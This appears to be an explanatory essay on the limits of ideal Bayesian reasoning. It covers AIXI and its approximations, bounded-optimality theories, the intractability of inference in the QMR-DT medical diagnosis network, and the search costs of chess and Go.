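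The sum runs over every environment program q that would have produced what the agent has seen so far, given what it has done. Excluding programs that don't match this history is Bayes' rule again. The factor 2^(-ℓ(q)) is the program's weight. V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect in environment q from now until the end of the agent's planning period. AIXI takes one action, observes the result, removes the programs that predicted a different one and repeats the calculation.

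For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and only two environment programs fit its history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, left gives 1 and right gives 4. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. With one press remaining, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent presses left. With ten presses remaining, it should try the right button first. If right gives 4, the agent can keep pressing it and collect 40. If not, it can switch to the left button and collect 9. The average reward is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2, against 10 for always pressing left. AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate rule for exploration.

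The sum over programs is uncomputable, and the search over policies would take a lot of computation even if the sum were computable. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations per step, each step can go 64 ways. Looking ahead ten steps means considering 64^10, or about 10^18, sequences.

### What Hutter claimed and what Leike proved

Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He expected it to be universally optimal but did not have a proof. By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation is calculated with AIXI's own prior. Hutter also showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, a property known as Pareto optimality.

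He knew that a much stronger guarantee was impossible. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two actions at the start. One leads to the maximum reward forever ("heaven") and the other to no reward forever ("hell"). In a second environment, the outcomes are swapped. Nothing the agent sees before its first choice tells it which environment it is in, so every agent fails completely in one of them. AIXI's infinite computing power can't remove this limit, because the agent lacks the information it needs to choose.

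Leike showed that the Pareto result is very weak, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even a policy that always presses the same button is Pareto optimal, because some environment rewards exactly that behaviour.

His other objection is that the prior depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does. This hardly matters for pure prediction, where changing the language adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior for any chosen policy, provided that the policy's rewards stay above some minimum. The prior puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from the policy leads to hell. An agent with this prior never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that departing would not lead to hell.

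Leike gives an example in which the agent earns 1 point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although tossing a coin would get half. The bias can be small. By his formula, a language that adds ten bits to every ordinary program is enough to hold the agent to the policy as long as it expects more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward.

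These languages are perverse, and Leike says that people should regard them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. He concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior. A Bayesian agent still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it might never learn about better options that it hasn't tried.

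A Thompson sampling agent explores more than AIXI. It draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's future rewards and the best available ones shrinks to zero, as long as the true environment is among those it considers. But the best available rewards are those the agent can still reach from its current situation. An agent caught in an inescapable trap therefore satisfies the theorem, because no policy could do better from there. An agent guaranteed to find every hidden reward has to explore the traps too.

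### Which versions a computer can approach

Only some uncomputable quantities can be approximated by a program. A quantity is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that converges on the right value, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike argues that any ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer could not approximate it.

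| Quantity | Computable? | Limit computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability for the next digit | No | Yes |
| The same, but counting only programs that print for ever | No | No |
| AIXI's exact best action | No | No |
| An action within a fixed margin of AIXI's best | No | Yes |
| An action within a fixed margin of the best in a known, computable environment | Yes | Yes |

Leike proved the two negative results in the last column for particular programming languages. Ties make AIXI's exact choice so hard to compute. If two actions look equally good, better estimates may never reveal whether they are exactly equal or differ in the trillionth decimal place. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can pick either one without settling that question.

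The last row shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. But even a "Yes" in the final column guarantees little, because the guesses might take longer than the age of the universe to become useful.

### The price of a bounded version

Hutter addressed AIXI's uncomputability with AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. In each round it runs all of them, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude programs with inflated estimates, it accepts only those it has proved never overestimate their reward.

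The number of programs grows as 2^l, so each action takes about t × 2^l steps. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is the length of about 12 characters of ordinary text. A computer that tried 10^18 of them a second would need 1.3 × 10^12 seconds, or about 40,000 years, to choose one action. With programs of 110 bits, it would need about 41 million years. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle programs only roughly one character longer in the same time.

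AIXItl also has to search for the proofs before it starts. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also by Hutter, gives the length of this one-time search as about L^2 × 2^L steps for proofs of up to L bits. If L is 1,000, which is short for a proof, the search takes around 10^307 steps.

Judged by AIXI's prior, AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the same bounds, if there is a short enough proof that the agent never overestimates its own expected reward. The guarantee does not cover an agent without such a proof, however well it performs.

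### Scaled-down versions that ran

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built a practical agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, by replacing both computationally demanding parts of AIXI with ones that need less computation.

For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with a family of trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and can look further back in some situations than in others. With up to five bits of context, there are 458,330 such trees. A method called context tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian average over all of them, giving more weight to simpler trees. Because the trees share branches, the method updates only six sets of counts for each new bit. So exact Bayesian updating over a very large set of hypotheses can take little computation when the set has the right structure.

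The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates a limited number of possible futures rather than working through all 10^18 sequences in a ten-step plan. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far, then compares the average rewards.

The longer paper on this agent, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), tested it on small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man that shows the player only part of its surroundings. Nobody told the agent the rules. It learned to play the small games almost perfectly, although some took hundreds of thousands of practice moves. At Pac-Man it kept improving but still made obvious mistakes.

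Veness and colleagues' claim that their approach largely preserves AIXI's generality seems generous, because a tree with a fixed context cannot represent a rule that depends on something the agent saw long ago, or one that requires counting without limit. Very short programs can express both kinds of rule. Because the agent only samples possible plans, it can also miss a good move that looks bad at first.

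Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictions with neural networks. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. The prediction with the lowest expected error on such data is the Bayesian average over the programs that generated it, so training pushes a network towards that average. The trained network doesn't list any programs, because most of the computation took place during training. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what the networks learned transferred to sequences from other sources.

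This approach gave up any guarantee about a particular prediction. The programs could run for only a limited number of steps, and a network of fixed size does a limited amount of computation before each answer, however hard the question. The networks also only made predictions, whereas AIXI has to choose actions.

### Advice for agents that cannot compute the answer

Solomonoff's method would predict the 10^100-th digit of pi with near certainty after seeing enough of the earlier digits, because a short program can print the digits of pi forever. But this doesn't help someone who has to bet on that digit using a real computer, since no computer can run the method.

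MacFie warns against using Solomonoff induction to model mathematical guesswork because its prior is uncomputable. A theory for limited reasoners has to balance the quality of an answer against the computation it requires, and a prior that cannot be computed cannot be the right compromise.

Computer scientists have tried to replace the ideal with standards that a real machine could meet. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long, so it runs out of time and loses every game. They propose judging whole programs instead of single moves. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it is likely to face. At least one such program always exists, because a given machine can hold only a finite number of programs.

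They illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts mail and must decide where to send each letter before the next one arrives. In a simple example, the machine has three procedures. One takes 2 seconds and has a quality score of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine uses the best answer it has by then. If it runs the procedures in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7, but the third never finishes in time. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the most accurate procedure would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

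On a machine twice as fast, running only the most accurate procedure would score 0.455, while running all three in order would score 0.435. The best program therefore depends on the hardware and may change when a designer gets a faster computer.

The difficulty is finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian can do it for simple cases like this one, but a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and they have not found the best one for chess. They also define a weaker standard that ignores constant-factor differences in speed, much as computer scientists do when they compare methods by how their running time grows. This standard is easier to meet, but it is less useful for predicting how well a program will do on a particular machine.

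Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2017) took another approach in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Their theory, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs with limited running time, and the prices must not let any of them make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this binary digit of pi is a 1" at 0.3 for one distant digit after another, a simple program could buy every share and make an average of about 0.2 on each, so the prices have to move towards 0.5. The prices also have to reflect any other pattern that a trader can compute quickly.

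A computer can run this market, but the known method is far too slow for practical use, and the guarantees apply only in the long run. The theory also doesn't tell an agent how to act. Oesterheld and colleagues note that choosing the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities fails, because the agent also has to estimate what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. Having the agent occasionally choose at random would solve the problem, but the researchers don't think rationality should require this.

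Their own theory, bounded inductive rationality, avoids the problem by learning only from actions the agent has taken. They show that an auction can produce such an agent. Each strategy recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A strategy that promises too much runs out of money. Every strategy also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record gets further chances.

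In a series of bets on distant binary digits of pi, a strategy that always bets on the digit can safely promise just under 0.5, while one that always takes the sure payment can promise exactly that payment. The sure-payment strategy therefore wins the auction when the payment is 0.6 and loses it when the payment is 0.3. After enough rounds, the agent chooses sensibly between the two options without computing any of the digits.

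If every strategy the agent tests runs within some time limit, the agent needs only a little more time than that, and the extra can grow as slowly as the designer likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can never be as fast as the strategies it tests, except in trivial cases. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, so it would not give up something today to gain more tomorrow, whereas AIXI would. And its guarantee covers only the long run, so it offers little help to someone with a single important decision to make.

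Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way to use, for instance, ten hours of computer time on any given problem. AI designers therefore have either standards that they can seldom check on a hard problem or guarantees with no time limit.

### Is the ideal a useful guide?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the ideal is a poor guide to real minds. In *Against strong bayesianism* he disputes the view that an ideal Bayesian agent shows what rationality is and should therefore shape how we think about less capable agents. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

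His main argument uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine invented by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead contains only a gigantic table with a response to every possible input. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every series of inputs that could occur in a million years. Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence for that long, but nobody would study it to learn how intelligence works, since it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has the same defect. It simulates every possible universe and discards those that do not match its observations, which he considers different from thinking, even if it gives the right answers.

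He also doubts that "be more Bayesian" is usable advice. In an invented dialogue, Alice takes it literally. She asks whether she should spend time on hypotheses about evil demons, since an ideal agent considers every hypothesis. She asks whether she can skip testing theories on new predictions, since an ideal agent learns no more from those than from old data. She also asks whether to ignore old observations, since an ideal agent has already absorbed all its past evidence. That rule would have stopped Einstein from counting Mercury's orbit in favour of his theory. Bob, who recommended the ideal, tells her each time to use common sense. Ngo concludes that most of the useful guidance comes from the common sense. He accepts that starting from base rates and treating beliefs as probabilities are good habits, but thinks they should be defended on their own merits.

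Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in a passage that Ngo quotes. He grants that we may not be able to compute the ideal answer, but holds that Bayesian probability theory will still explain why any approximation succeeds or fails.

There is some evidence for that reply. Veness and colleagues started from AIXI's formula, approximated each part separately and got an agent that learned games. The formula also helps explain the agent's failures, since one can ask which hypotheses the trees leave out and which futures the simulations miss. Blockhead's table doesn't help in this way because it has no parts to approximate. Leike's requirement that an ideal be limit computable also rules out some ideals that no series of improvements could reach.

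But designers can't tell from a description of the ideal which shortcut to take, and the ideal may be a bad place to start. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but could not prove, that designing an agent to find the perfect answer and then speeding it up was the wrong way to build a good one. DQN, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2013, fits their suspicion. It learned to play Atari video games well from screen images, and its designers did not try to approximate AIXI. By Leike's account, it reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. DQN trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, without using a prior over environments or simulating the future. The comparison with MC-AIXI-CTW is rough, because DQN came several years later and used a different kind of learning on different games.

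## Medical diagnosis, where exact and approximate inference are both hard

AIXI is uncomputable because its hypotheses include every possible program. Medical diagnosis has far fewer hypotheses, which are combinations of known diseases, so a computer could in principle go through them all. Medical knowledge also gives rough figures for how often each disease causes each symptom. Around 1990, researchers built a model of this kind for internal medicine. Exact inference was too slow for most of the difficult cases they tried, and theorists proved that approximate inference with guaranteed accuracy is also hard in general.

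### Two diseases and a fever

The researchers used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In a diagnostic network, the arrows run from diseases to the findings they can cause, such as symptoms and test results. The table for a finding depends only on the diseases whose arrows point to it, so the network doesn't require a probability for every combination of all the variables, unlike the full table for the car.

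Suppose 1% of patients have disease A and 2% have disease B, independently of each other. A causes fever with probability 0.8, B causes it with probability 0.5, and nothing else does. A patient with both diseases escapes fever only if both fail to cause it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This way of combining causes is called a noisy-OR. Suppose also that A causes a rash with probability 0.1 and B causes one with probability 0.6. A million patients would then divide up like this:

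| Diseases | Patients | With fever | With fever and rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 970,200 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 9,800 | 7,840 | 784 |
| B only | 19,800 | 9,900 | 5,940 |
| Both | 200 | 180 | 115 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 17,920 | 6,839 |

Of the 17,920 patients with fever, 8,020 have A and 10,080 have B, so a patient with fever has about a 45% chance of having A and a 56% chance of having B. These add up to slightly more than 100% because a few patients have both diseases.

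If the patient also has a rash, the probability of A falls to 13% and that of B rises to 89%. If the patient has no rash, A rises to 64% and B falls to 36%. A rash alone would raise A from 1% to about 9%, since A sometimes causes rashes. In a patient with fever, a rash lowers A because it points to B, which is enough to explain the fever. A program therefore can't score each disease separately by adding up points for each finding, because the findings link the diseases, and a large network has thousands of such links.

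### Six hundred diseases

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network version of Quick Medical Reference, a large diagnostic program for internal medicine. It covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (reissued 2013) describes a version with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. Specifying this version takes only about 45,000 numbers, but 600 diseases can combine in 2^600 ways, or about 4 × 10^180.

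Heckerman (1989, reissued 2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, found a way to avoid listing the combinations. His method, Quickscore, starts from the fact that the absence of a finding is easy to handle. In the example, a patient has no fever only if neither disease causes one:

P(no fever) = (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) × (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) = 0.98208

There is one bracket for each disease, so 600 diseases need 600 brackets instead of 2^600 terms. Subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.01792, which matches the 17,920 patients with fever. For a patient with both fever and a rash, the method adds and subtracts four such products:

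P(fever and rash) = 1 − P(no fever) − P(no rash) + P(neither) = 1 − 0.98208 − 0.98701 + 0.97593 = 0.00684

Three positive findings need eight products, and each further one doubles the number. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of diseases.

Quickscore could usually handle nine positive findings in less than a minute on Heckerman's Macintosh II. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999, reissued 2011), Jaakkola and Jordan ran Quickscore ten years later on a much faster machine. Their timings imply that 20 findings took about a minute. The 11 extra findings correspond to a speed-up of roughly 2,000 times.

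Jaakkola and Jordan wanted to solve 48 difficult cases from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors discuss a puzzling patient. Half had 36 or more positive findings, one had 61, and only four had 20 or fewer. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case. If the running time doubles with each additional positive finding, their own timings imply about six weeks for a case with 36 findings and nearly 4 million years for the one with 61, so any average depends heavily on the few largest cases.

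On a computer a thousand times faster, the case with 36 findings would take about an hour and the one with 61 would still take almost 4,000 years. Even the smaller case would need more precise arithmetic as well as more speed, because Quickscore gets a tiny answer by adding and subtracting numbers that nearly cancel, and the rounding errors can be larger than the answer. Jaakkola and Jordan's program began to have this problem at 16 findings.

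### Hiding a logic puzzle in a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no method can be fast for every network unless P = NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the problem is hard essentially because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes*, show how to do this for the small formula "either x1 and x2 are both false, or x3 is false". The network has a fair coin toss for each of the three variables and a further variable for each logical step, with a table that follows the rules of logic. The last variable is true exactly when the formula is true. Five of the eight possible settings satisfy the formula, so the last variable is true with probability 5/8. For a formula with n variables, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. A fast method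 for exact inference would therefore quickly show whether any such formula has a solution, and how many it has.

A formula with 100 variables and a single solution gives a probability of about 8 × 10^-31. A doctor would round that to zero, so this proof doesn't rule out a fast method that is accurate to within a few percentage points. When nothing has been observed, a program can easily get that accuracy by simulating 10,000 patients and counting how many have a given disease. But diagnosis starts from observations, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a probability given observations is NP-hard too.

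Their result covers two kinds of guarantee. The first is that the answer is within a fixed factor of the truth, such as between half and twice the exact probability. An algorithm with this guarantee would distinguish 8 × 10^-31 from zero, so it would solve the puzzle directly. The second is that the answer is within a fixed number of percentage points of the truth, and for this guarantee the observations matter.

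Suppose a program treats the formula's truth as an observation and asks how probable it is that x1 is true, using a method whose answers are guaranteed only to be within 49 percentage points of the exact probability. If the answer is 50% or more, the exact probability must be above zero, so at least one solution has x1 true. If the answer is below 50%, the exact probability must be below 100%, so at least one solution has x1 false. The program fixes x1 accordingly and asks about x2. After 100 questions it has set every variable and can quickly check the result. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one.

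Randomized methods face almost the same obstacle. Huggins explains that if a fast randomized method were right with high probability, randomized programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most theorists doubt is possible.

The puzzle networks contain probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 because logical rules are deterministic. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, link the hardness to such extreme values. Their condition for a fast randomized method, as Huggins describes it, limits how much the probability of any value can change when its direct causes change. The fever example violates this condition because the probability of fever is 0 when neither A nor B is present and 0.9 when both are.

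### "Approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability"

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and other abilities as Bayesian inference. They know that the exact calculation would be too slow for a brain, and often say that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this explanation is incomplete.

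Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, which in medicine would be the most probable complete list of the patient's diseases. Finding that list is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find a list whose probability exceeds 1%, or any other fixed level between 0 and 100%.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that people use approximations, and that approximate programs often run fast and give good answers. They infer that those programs are working on a restricted set of tractable problems. A scientist who claims that the brain approximates Bayesian inference should therefore say which problems the brain can handle this way and why those problems are tractable. The same applies to claims that an AI system approximates an ideal Bayesian agent.

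One restriction that works is to limit a network's treewidth, which measures how densely its variables depend on each other. To find it, you connect all the direct causes of each variable to one another, then group the variables into overlapping clusters that form a branching structure without loops, keeping the largest cluster as small as possible. The treewidth is one less than the size of that cluster. In a chain of 1,000 yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before it, every cluster has two members and the treewidth is 1. A program can then compute an exact answer from 999 tables of four entries each instead of one table of 2^1000 entries.

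Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no method can be fast on arbitrary networks with high treewidth, provided that a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true. They allow that a method might still be fast on a particular class of these networks by exploiting some other feature.

QMR-DT shows why that exception matters. In the conference cases, Jaakkola and Jordan found that the largest group of mutually linked variables typically had about 150 members, so its table would need more than 10^45 entries. A method that relied on treewidth alone would fail. Quickscore can still solve a case with ten positive findings quickly because it exploits the noisy-OR rule, which treewidth doesn't reflect. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout,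 2016) points out that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable.

Exact and approximate inference are both NP-hard, but Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding that they are "equally hard" in practice. Engineers can rarely solve the equations for fluid flow exactly, yet numerical approximations work well for large classes of flows.

### Searching and sampling

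One shortcut is to ignore the possibility that a patient has many diseases at once. Henrion (1991, reissued 2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, argues that combinations of more than five or six diseases have negligible probability because each extra disease is so improbable. With 576 diseases, there are about 500 billion combinations of up to five, compared with 10^173 in all. Henrion's program searched the promising combinations first, and it worked on patients with few diseases. Jaakkola and Jordan note that Quickscore could also solve those cases, while the conference patients often had several diseases.

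Sampling avoids the list. Simulating patients and keeping only those who match the real patient's findings, as with the cars in the garage, discards nearly all of them when there are many findings. In likelihood weighting, the program simulates only the diseases, then weights each simulated patient by how probable those diseases make the real patient's findings. In the fever example, a patient with only A gets a weight of 0.8 and one with only B gets 0.5. This is more efficient, but about 97% of the simulated patients have neither disease and get a weight of zero. Better versions use the early samples to simulate plausible diseases more often.

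With enough samples, the estimate approaches the exact answer, but it can be hard to tell how many are enough. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that for one standard way of calculating the required number, it is NP-hard even to determine whether that number is finite. A run can also look stable when it has never sampled a group of explanations.

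Jaakkola and Jordan ran an improved likelihood-weighting program twice on all 48 conference cases, with 400,000 samples each time. The two runs gave very different probabilities for many diseases. There were only 24 cases in which both runs gave a probability for the patient's findings roughly within limits the researchers had calculated by another method.

### Replacing the hard part of the formula

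That other method was variational inference, which replaces a difficult formula with a simpler one and then adjusts the simpler one to fit as well as possible. In QMR-DT, the difficulty comes from positive findings. The probability of one has the form

P(finding present) = 1 − e^(−x)

where x adds up a contribution from each disease the patient has, plus a small amount for causes outside the model. The "1 minus" forces Quickscore to double its work for every positive finding. Jaakkola and Jordan replace the formula with an upper limit, e^(ξx − c). The number ξ is adjustable, and c depends only on ξ. Since x is a sum over diseases, this simpler expression splits into a separate factor for each disease, and the program can update the diseases one at a time. It chooses the value of ξ that makes the upper limit as low as possible.

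The replacement can be inaccurate when few diseases are involved. In the two-disease example, replacing the fever formula gives a probability of about 21% for A and about 8% for B, while the exact figures are 45% and 56%. The simplified formula also gives a patient with neither disease a 15% chance of fever, although the true chance is zero. Jaakkola and Jordan expected the method to do better in a dense network, where many small contributions average out. They also used Quickscore, an exact method, for the findings where the replacement reduced accuracy most.

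The measure of accuracy was how far down the program's ranking a doctor would have to read to find all 20 of the diseases that were actually most probable. A perfect ranking would score 20.

| Cases | Method | Time per case | Diseases to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with exact answers | Exact (Quickscore) | 26.9 seconds | 20 |
| 4 with exact answers | Variational, 8 findings exact | 0.11 seconds | 23 |
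| 4 with exact answers | The same 8 findings, the rest ignored | about 0.1 seconds | more than 50 |
| 24 harder cases | Variational, 12 findings exact | 0.29 seconds | 30 |
| 24 harder cases | Sampling | 8.83 seconds | 70 |

The results for the four solvable cases are impressive, though the program handled a large share of the findings in them exactly. The results for the harder cases are less certain, because nobody had the exact answers. Jaakkola and Jordan used their long sampling runs instead, but only for the 24 cases in which those runs agreed with the variational limits. That choice probably left out the cases on which one or both methods did badly.

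They also tried to calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on each disease's probability. Across the 48 cases, about a third of these ranges were narrow and nearly half were too wide to be useful. They blamed much of this on rounding errors in Quickscore.

### Passing messages around a loop

Loopy belief propagation is a third approach. Each variable in the network repeatedly sends its neighbours a message, a short list of numbers that summarizes the evidence on its side of the link. Each neighbour combines the messages it receives and sends new ones. If the network has no loops, the numbers soon settle on the exact answers, but most diagnostic networks have loops. In the two-disease example, A links to fever, fever to B, B to rash and rash back to A, so the same evidence can travel around the loop and be counted more than once.

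Engineers had already used an equivalent method with great success to correct errors in digital messages. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested the method on four kinds of network in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999, reissued 2013). On three of them, including a real network for monitoring intensive-care patients, it settled after about 9 to 15 rounds on answers close to the exact ones.

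Loopy belief propagation failed on QMR-DT. The researchers tried it on the four conference cases that Quickscore could solve, and in all four, nearly all the disease probabilities kept jumping between two values. Averaging the two values didn't help, because the average usually didn't match the exact answer. Making the messages change more gradually stopped the jumping in three of the four cases, but some of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong.

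Murphy and colleagues then looked for the cause. The method had worked well on a small artificial network with the same layout as QMR-DT. One difference was that the diseases in the small network had random priors between 0 and 1, while those in the real network had priors typically around one in a thousand. When the researchers gave the small network low priors, the method's answers began to jump there too. When they gave the real network random priors, the method settled in all four cases and its answers agreed closely with Quickscore's, although those answers applied to an imaginary population in which every disease is common. The researchers suspected that low priors caused trouble by making the patients' many positive findings very unusual, but an experiment on another network didn't support that explanation.

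### When the test result itself is hard to read

In QMR-DT, it's easy to calculate how probable the findings are given any one combination of diseases, but inference is hard because there are so many combinations. The preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 31 August 2026) shows that inference can be hard even with only two possibilities.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is either sick or healthy. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 6, so the doctor should treat if the probability of sickness is above 50%. A laboratory machine reports one of two results. The doctor has the complete program that produces the result from the patient's condition and some random digits, but has no table of how often each result occurs in sick and healthy patients. In Liu's model, the decision maker has to work out those frequencies from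 the program.

Liu proves that a fast method can make the exact Bayes-optimal choice for every such program only if one action is best in every state, in which case the doctor can ignore the result. The proof assumes that no fast method can always tell whether most settings of a formula satisfy it, which is an even safer assumption than P ≠ NP. To see the idea, suppose someone writes a formula into the machine's program so that, after a certain result, the probability of sickness is

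40% + 20% × (share of settings that satisfy the formula)

For the formula with 5 solutions out of 8, that is 52.5%, so the doctor should treat. In general, the doctor should treat exactly when more than half the settings satisfy the formula. A doctor who always chose correctly would therefore be solving a problem that theorists believe is intractable.

This finding alone is not very alarming, because the wrong choice can be almost as good as the right one. With 100 variables, for example, the probability of sickness might differ from 50% by less than 10^-30. Liu therefore asks whether a fast method could guarantee some fraction of the best possible payoff after every result. Always treating guarantees 60%, since at worst it earns 6 when the best choice would earn 10. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even slightly more.

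The proof resembles the argument about approximate probabilities. A solver fills in a formula's first variable both ways, which gives two shorter formulas. It then writes a program that can produce a certain result in a sick patient only if the first shorter formula has a solution, and in a healthy patient only if the second one has. If the doctor's method is to treat after that result, the result can't be proof of health, because treating a healthy patient earns only 60%. So the second formula can't be the only one with a solution, and the solver can safely drop it. If the method is to wait, the solver can drop the first. Repeating this for each variable leaves one complete setting to check.

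A doctor might accept a few bad decisions in exchange for a good average. If half the patients are sick, always treating earns 8 on average, or 80% of what perfect knowledge would earn. Liu proves that beating this benchmark for every possible program is also intractable, under a stronger assumption that several encryption schemes depend on. The proof requires a machine with a huge number of possible results.

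Sampling works when the number of possible results is small. The doctor can run the machine's program many times for a sick patient and many times for a healthy one, count how often each result appears, and use the counts to choose the best action. In this example with ten possible results, Liu's formula shows that about 7,600 runs for each condition are enough to be 99% sure of earning at least 95% of the best average payoff. If the machine reports 20 yes/no findings together, there are about a million possible results, and the formula gives about 450 million runs. Sampling a full record of 4,000 findings would be hopeless without some knowledge of how the findings depend on the diseases, such as the noisy-OR rule.

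### Ordinary patients

These are all worst-case results, and the hard cases are built by encoding logic puzzles in the probabilities. Nobody has shown that the probabilities involved in real illnesses encode such puzzles. Liu says that particular sources of signals may be easy to interpret, and suggests studying how often hard ones occur in realistic settings. Protein folding is also hard in the worst case, but it has become largely practical for the proteins found in nature.

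Real cases can be harder than the ones researchers invent, though. Loopy belief propagation did well on random networks but failed on the real one, because real diseases are rare. Researchers could discover this only by testing it against exact answers, which were available for just four of the 48 conference cases.

The theorems apply to human doctors as much as to machines. A doctor who diagnoses a patient with 36 positive findings hasn't gone through 10^180 combinations either, so the hardness of exact inference is no reason to think that a program couldn't diagnose better than people do. But it is a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent program would always work out the correct diagnosis from the chart. Sometimes it is more practical to run another test, because a finding that only one of the leading diseases can cause may settle a question that would take years to calculate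 from the existing findings.

An exact answer from QMR-DT is exact only for the model, and Heckerman lists several ways in which the model simplifies medicine. It treats every disease as either present or absent, with no degrees of severity, and it assumes that diseases occur independently, although some cause others. Quickscore depends on some of these simplifications, and Heckerman says that it has no straightforward extension to diseases that depend on each other. A more realistic model could give better diagnoses if someone could solve it exactly, but it would be harder to solve.

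## Chess and Go, superhuman play without perfect play

The rules of chess describe the game completely, whereas a diagnostic network only approximates medicine. Both players see the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and a program can practise against itself as much as the available computing power allows. The only obstacle to perfect play is limited computing power. Nobody has overcome it, but programs have been able to beat the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016.

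### What perfect play would take

In principle, a program can find perfect play by working backwards from the end of the game. It first labels every finished position as a win, loss or draw. A position one move earlier is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Otherwise it is a draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position.

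A program can also search ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking eight moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining 35^8 positions, or about 2 trillion. The number of positions grows faster in Go. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go.

Alpha-beta search, a standard method, skips moves that cannot affect the result. If one move keeps a draw and another lets the opponent win at once, the program doesn't need to look at the opponent's other replies to the losing move. At best this halves the exponent, which reduces 2 trillion positions to about 1.5 million, but the number still grows exponentially with search depth.

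| Game | Possible positions | Perfect result from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Draw |
| Chess | about 10^47 | Unknown |
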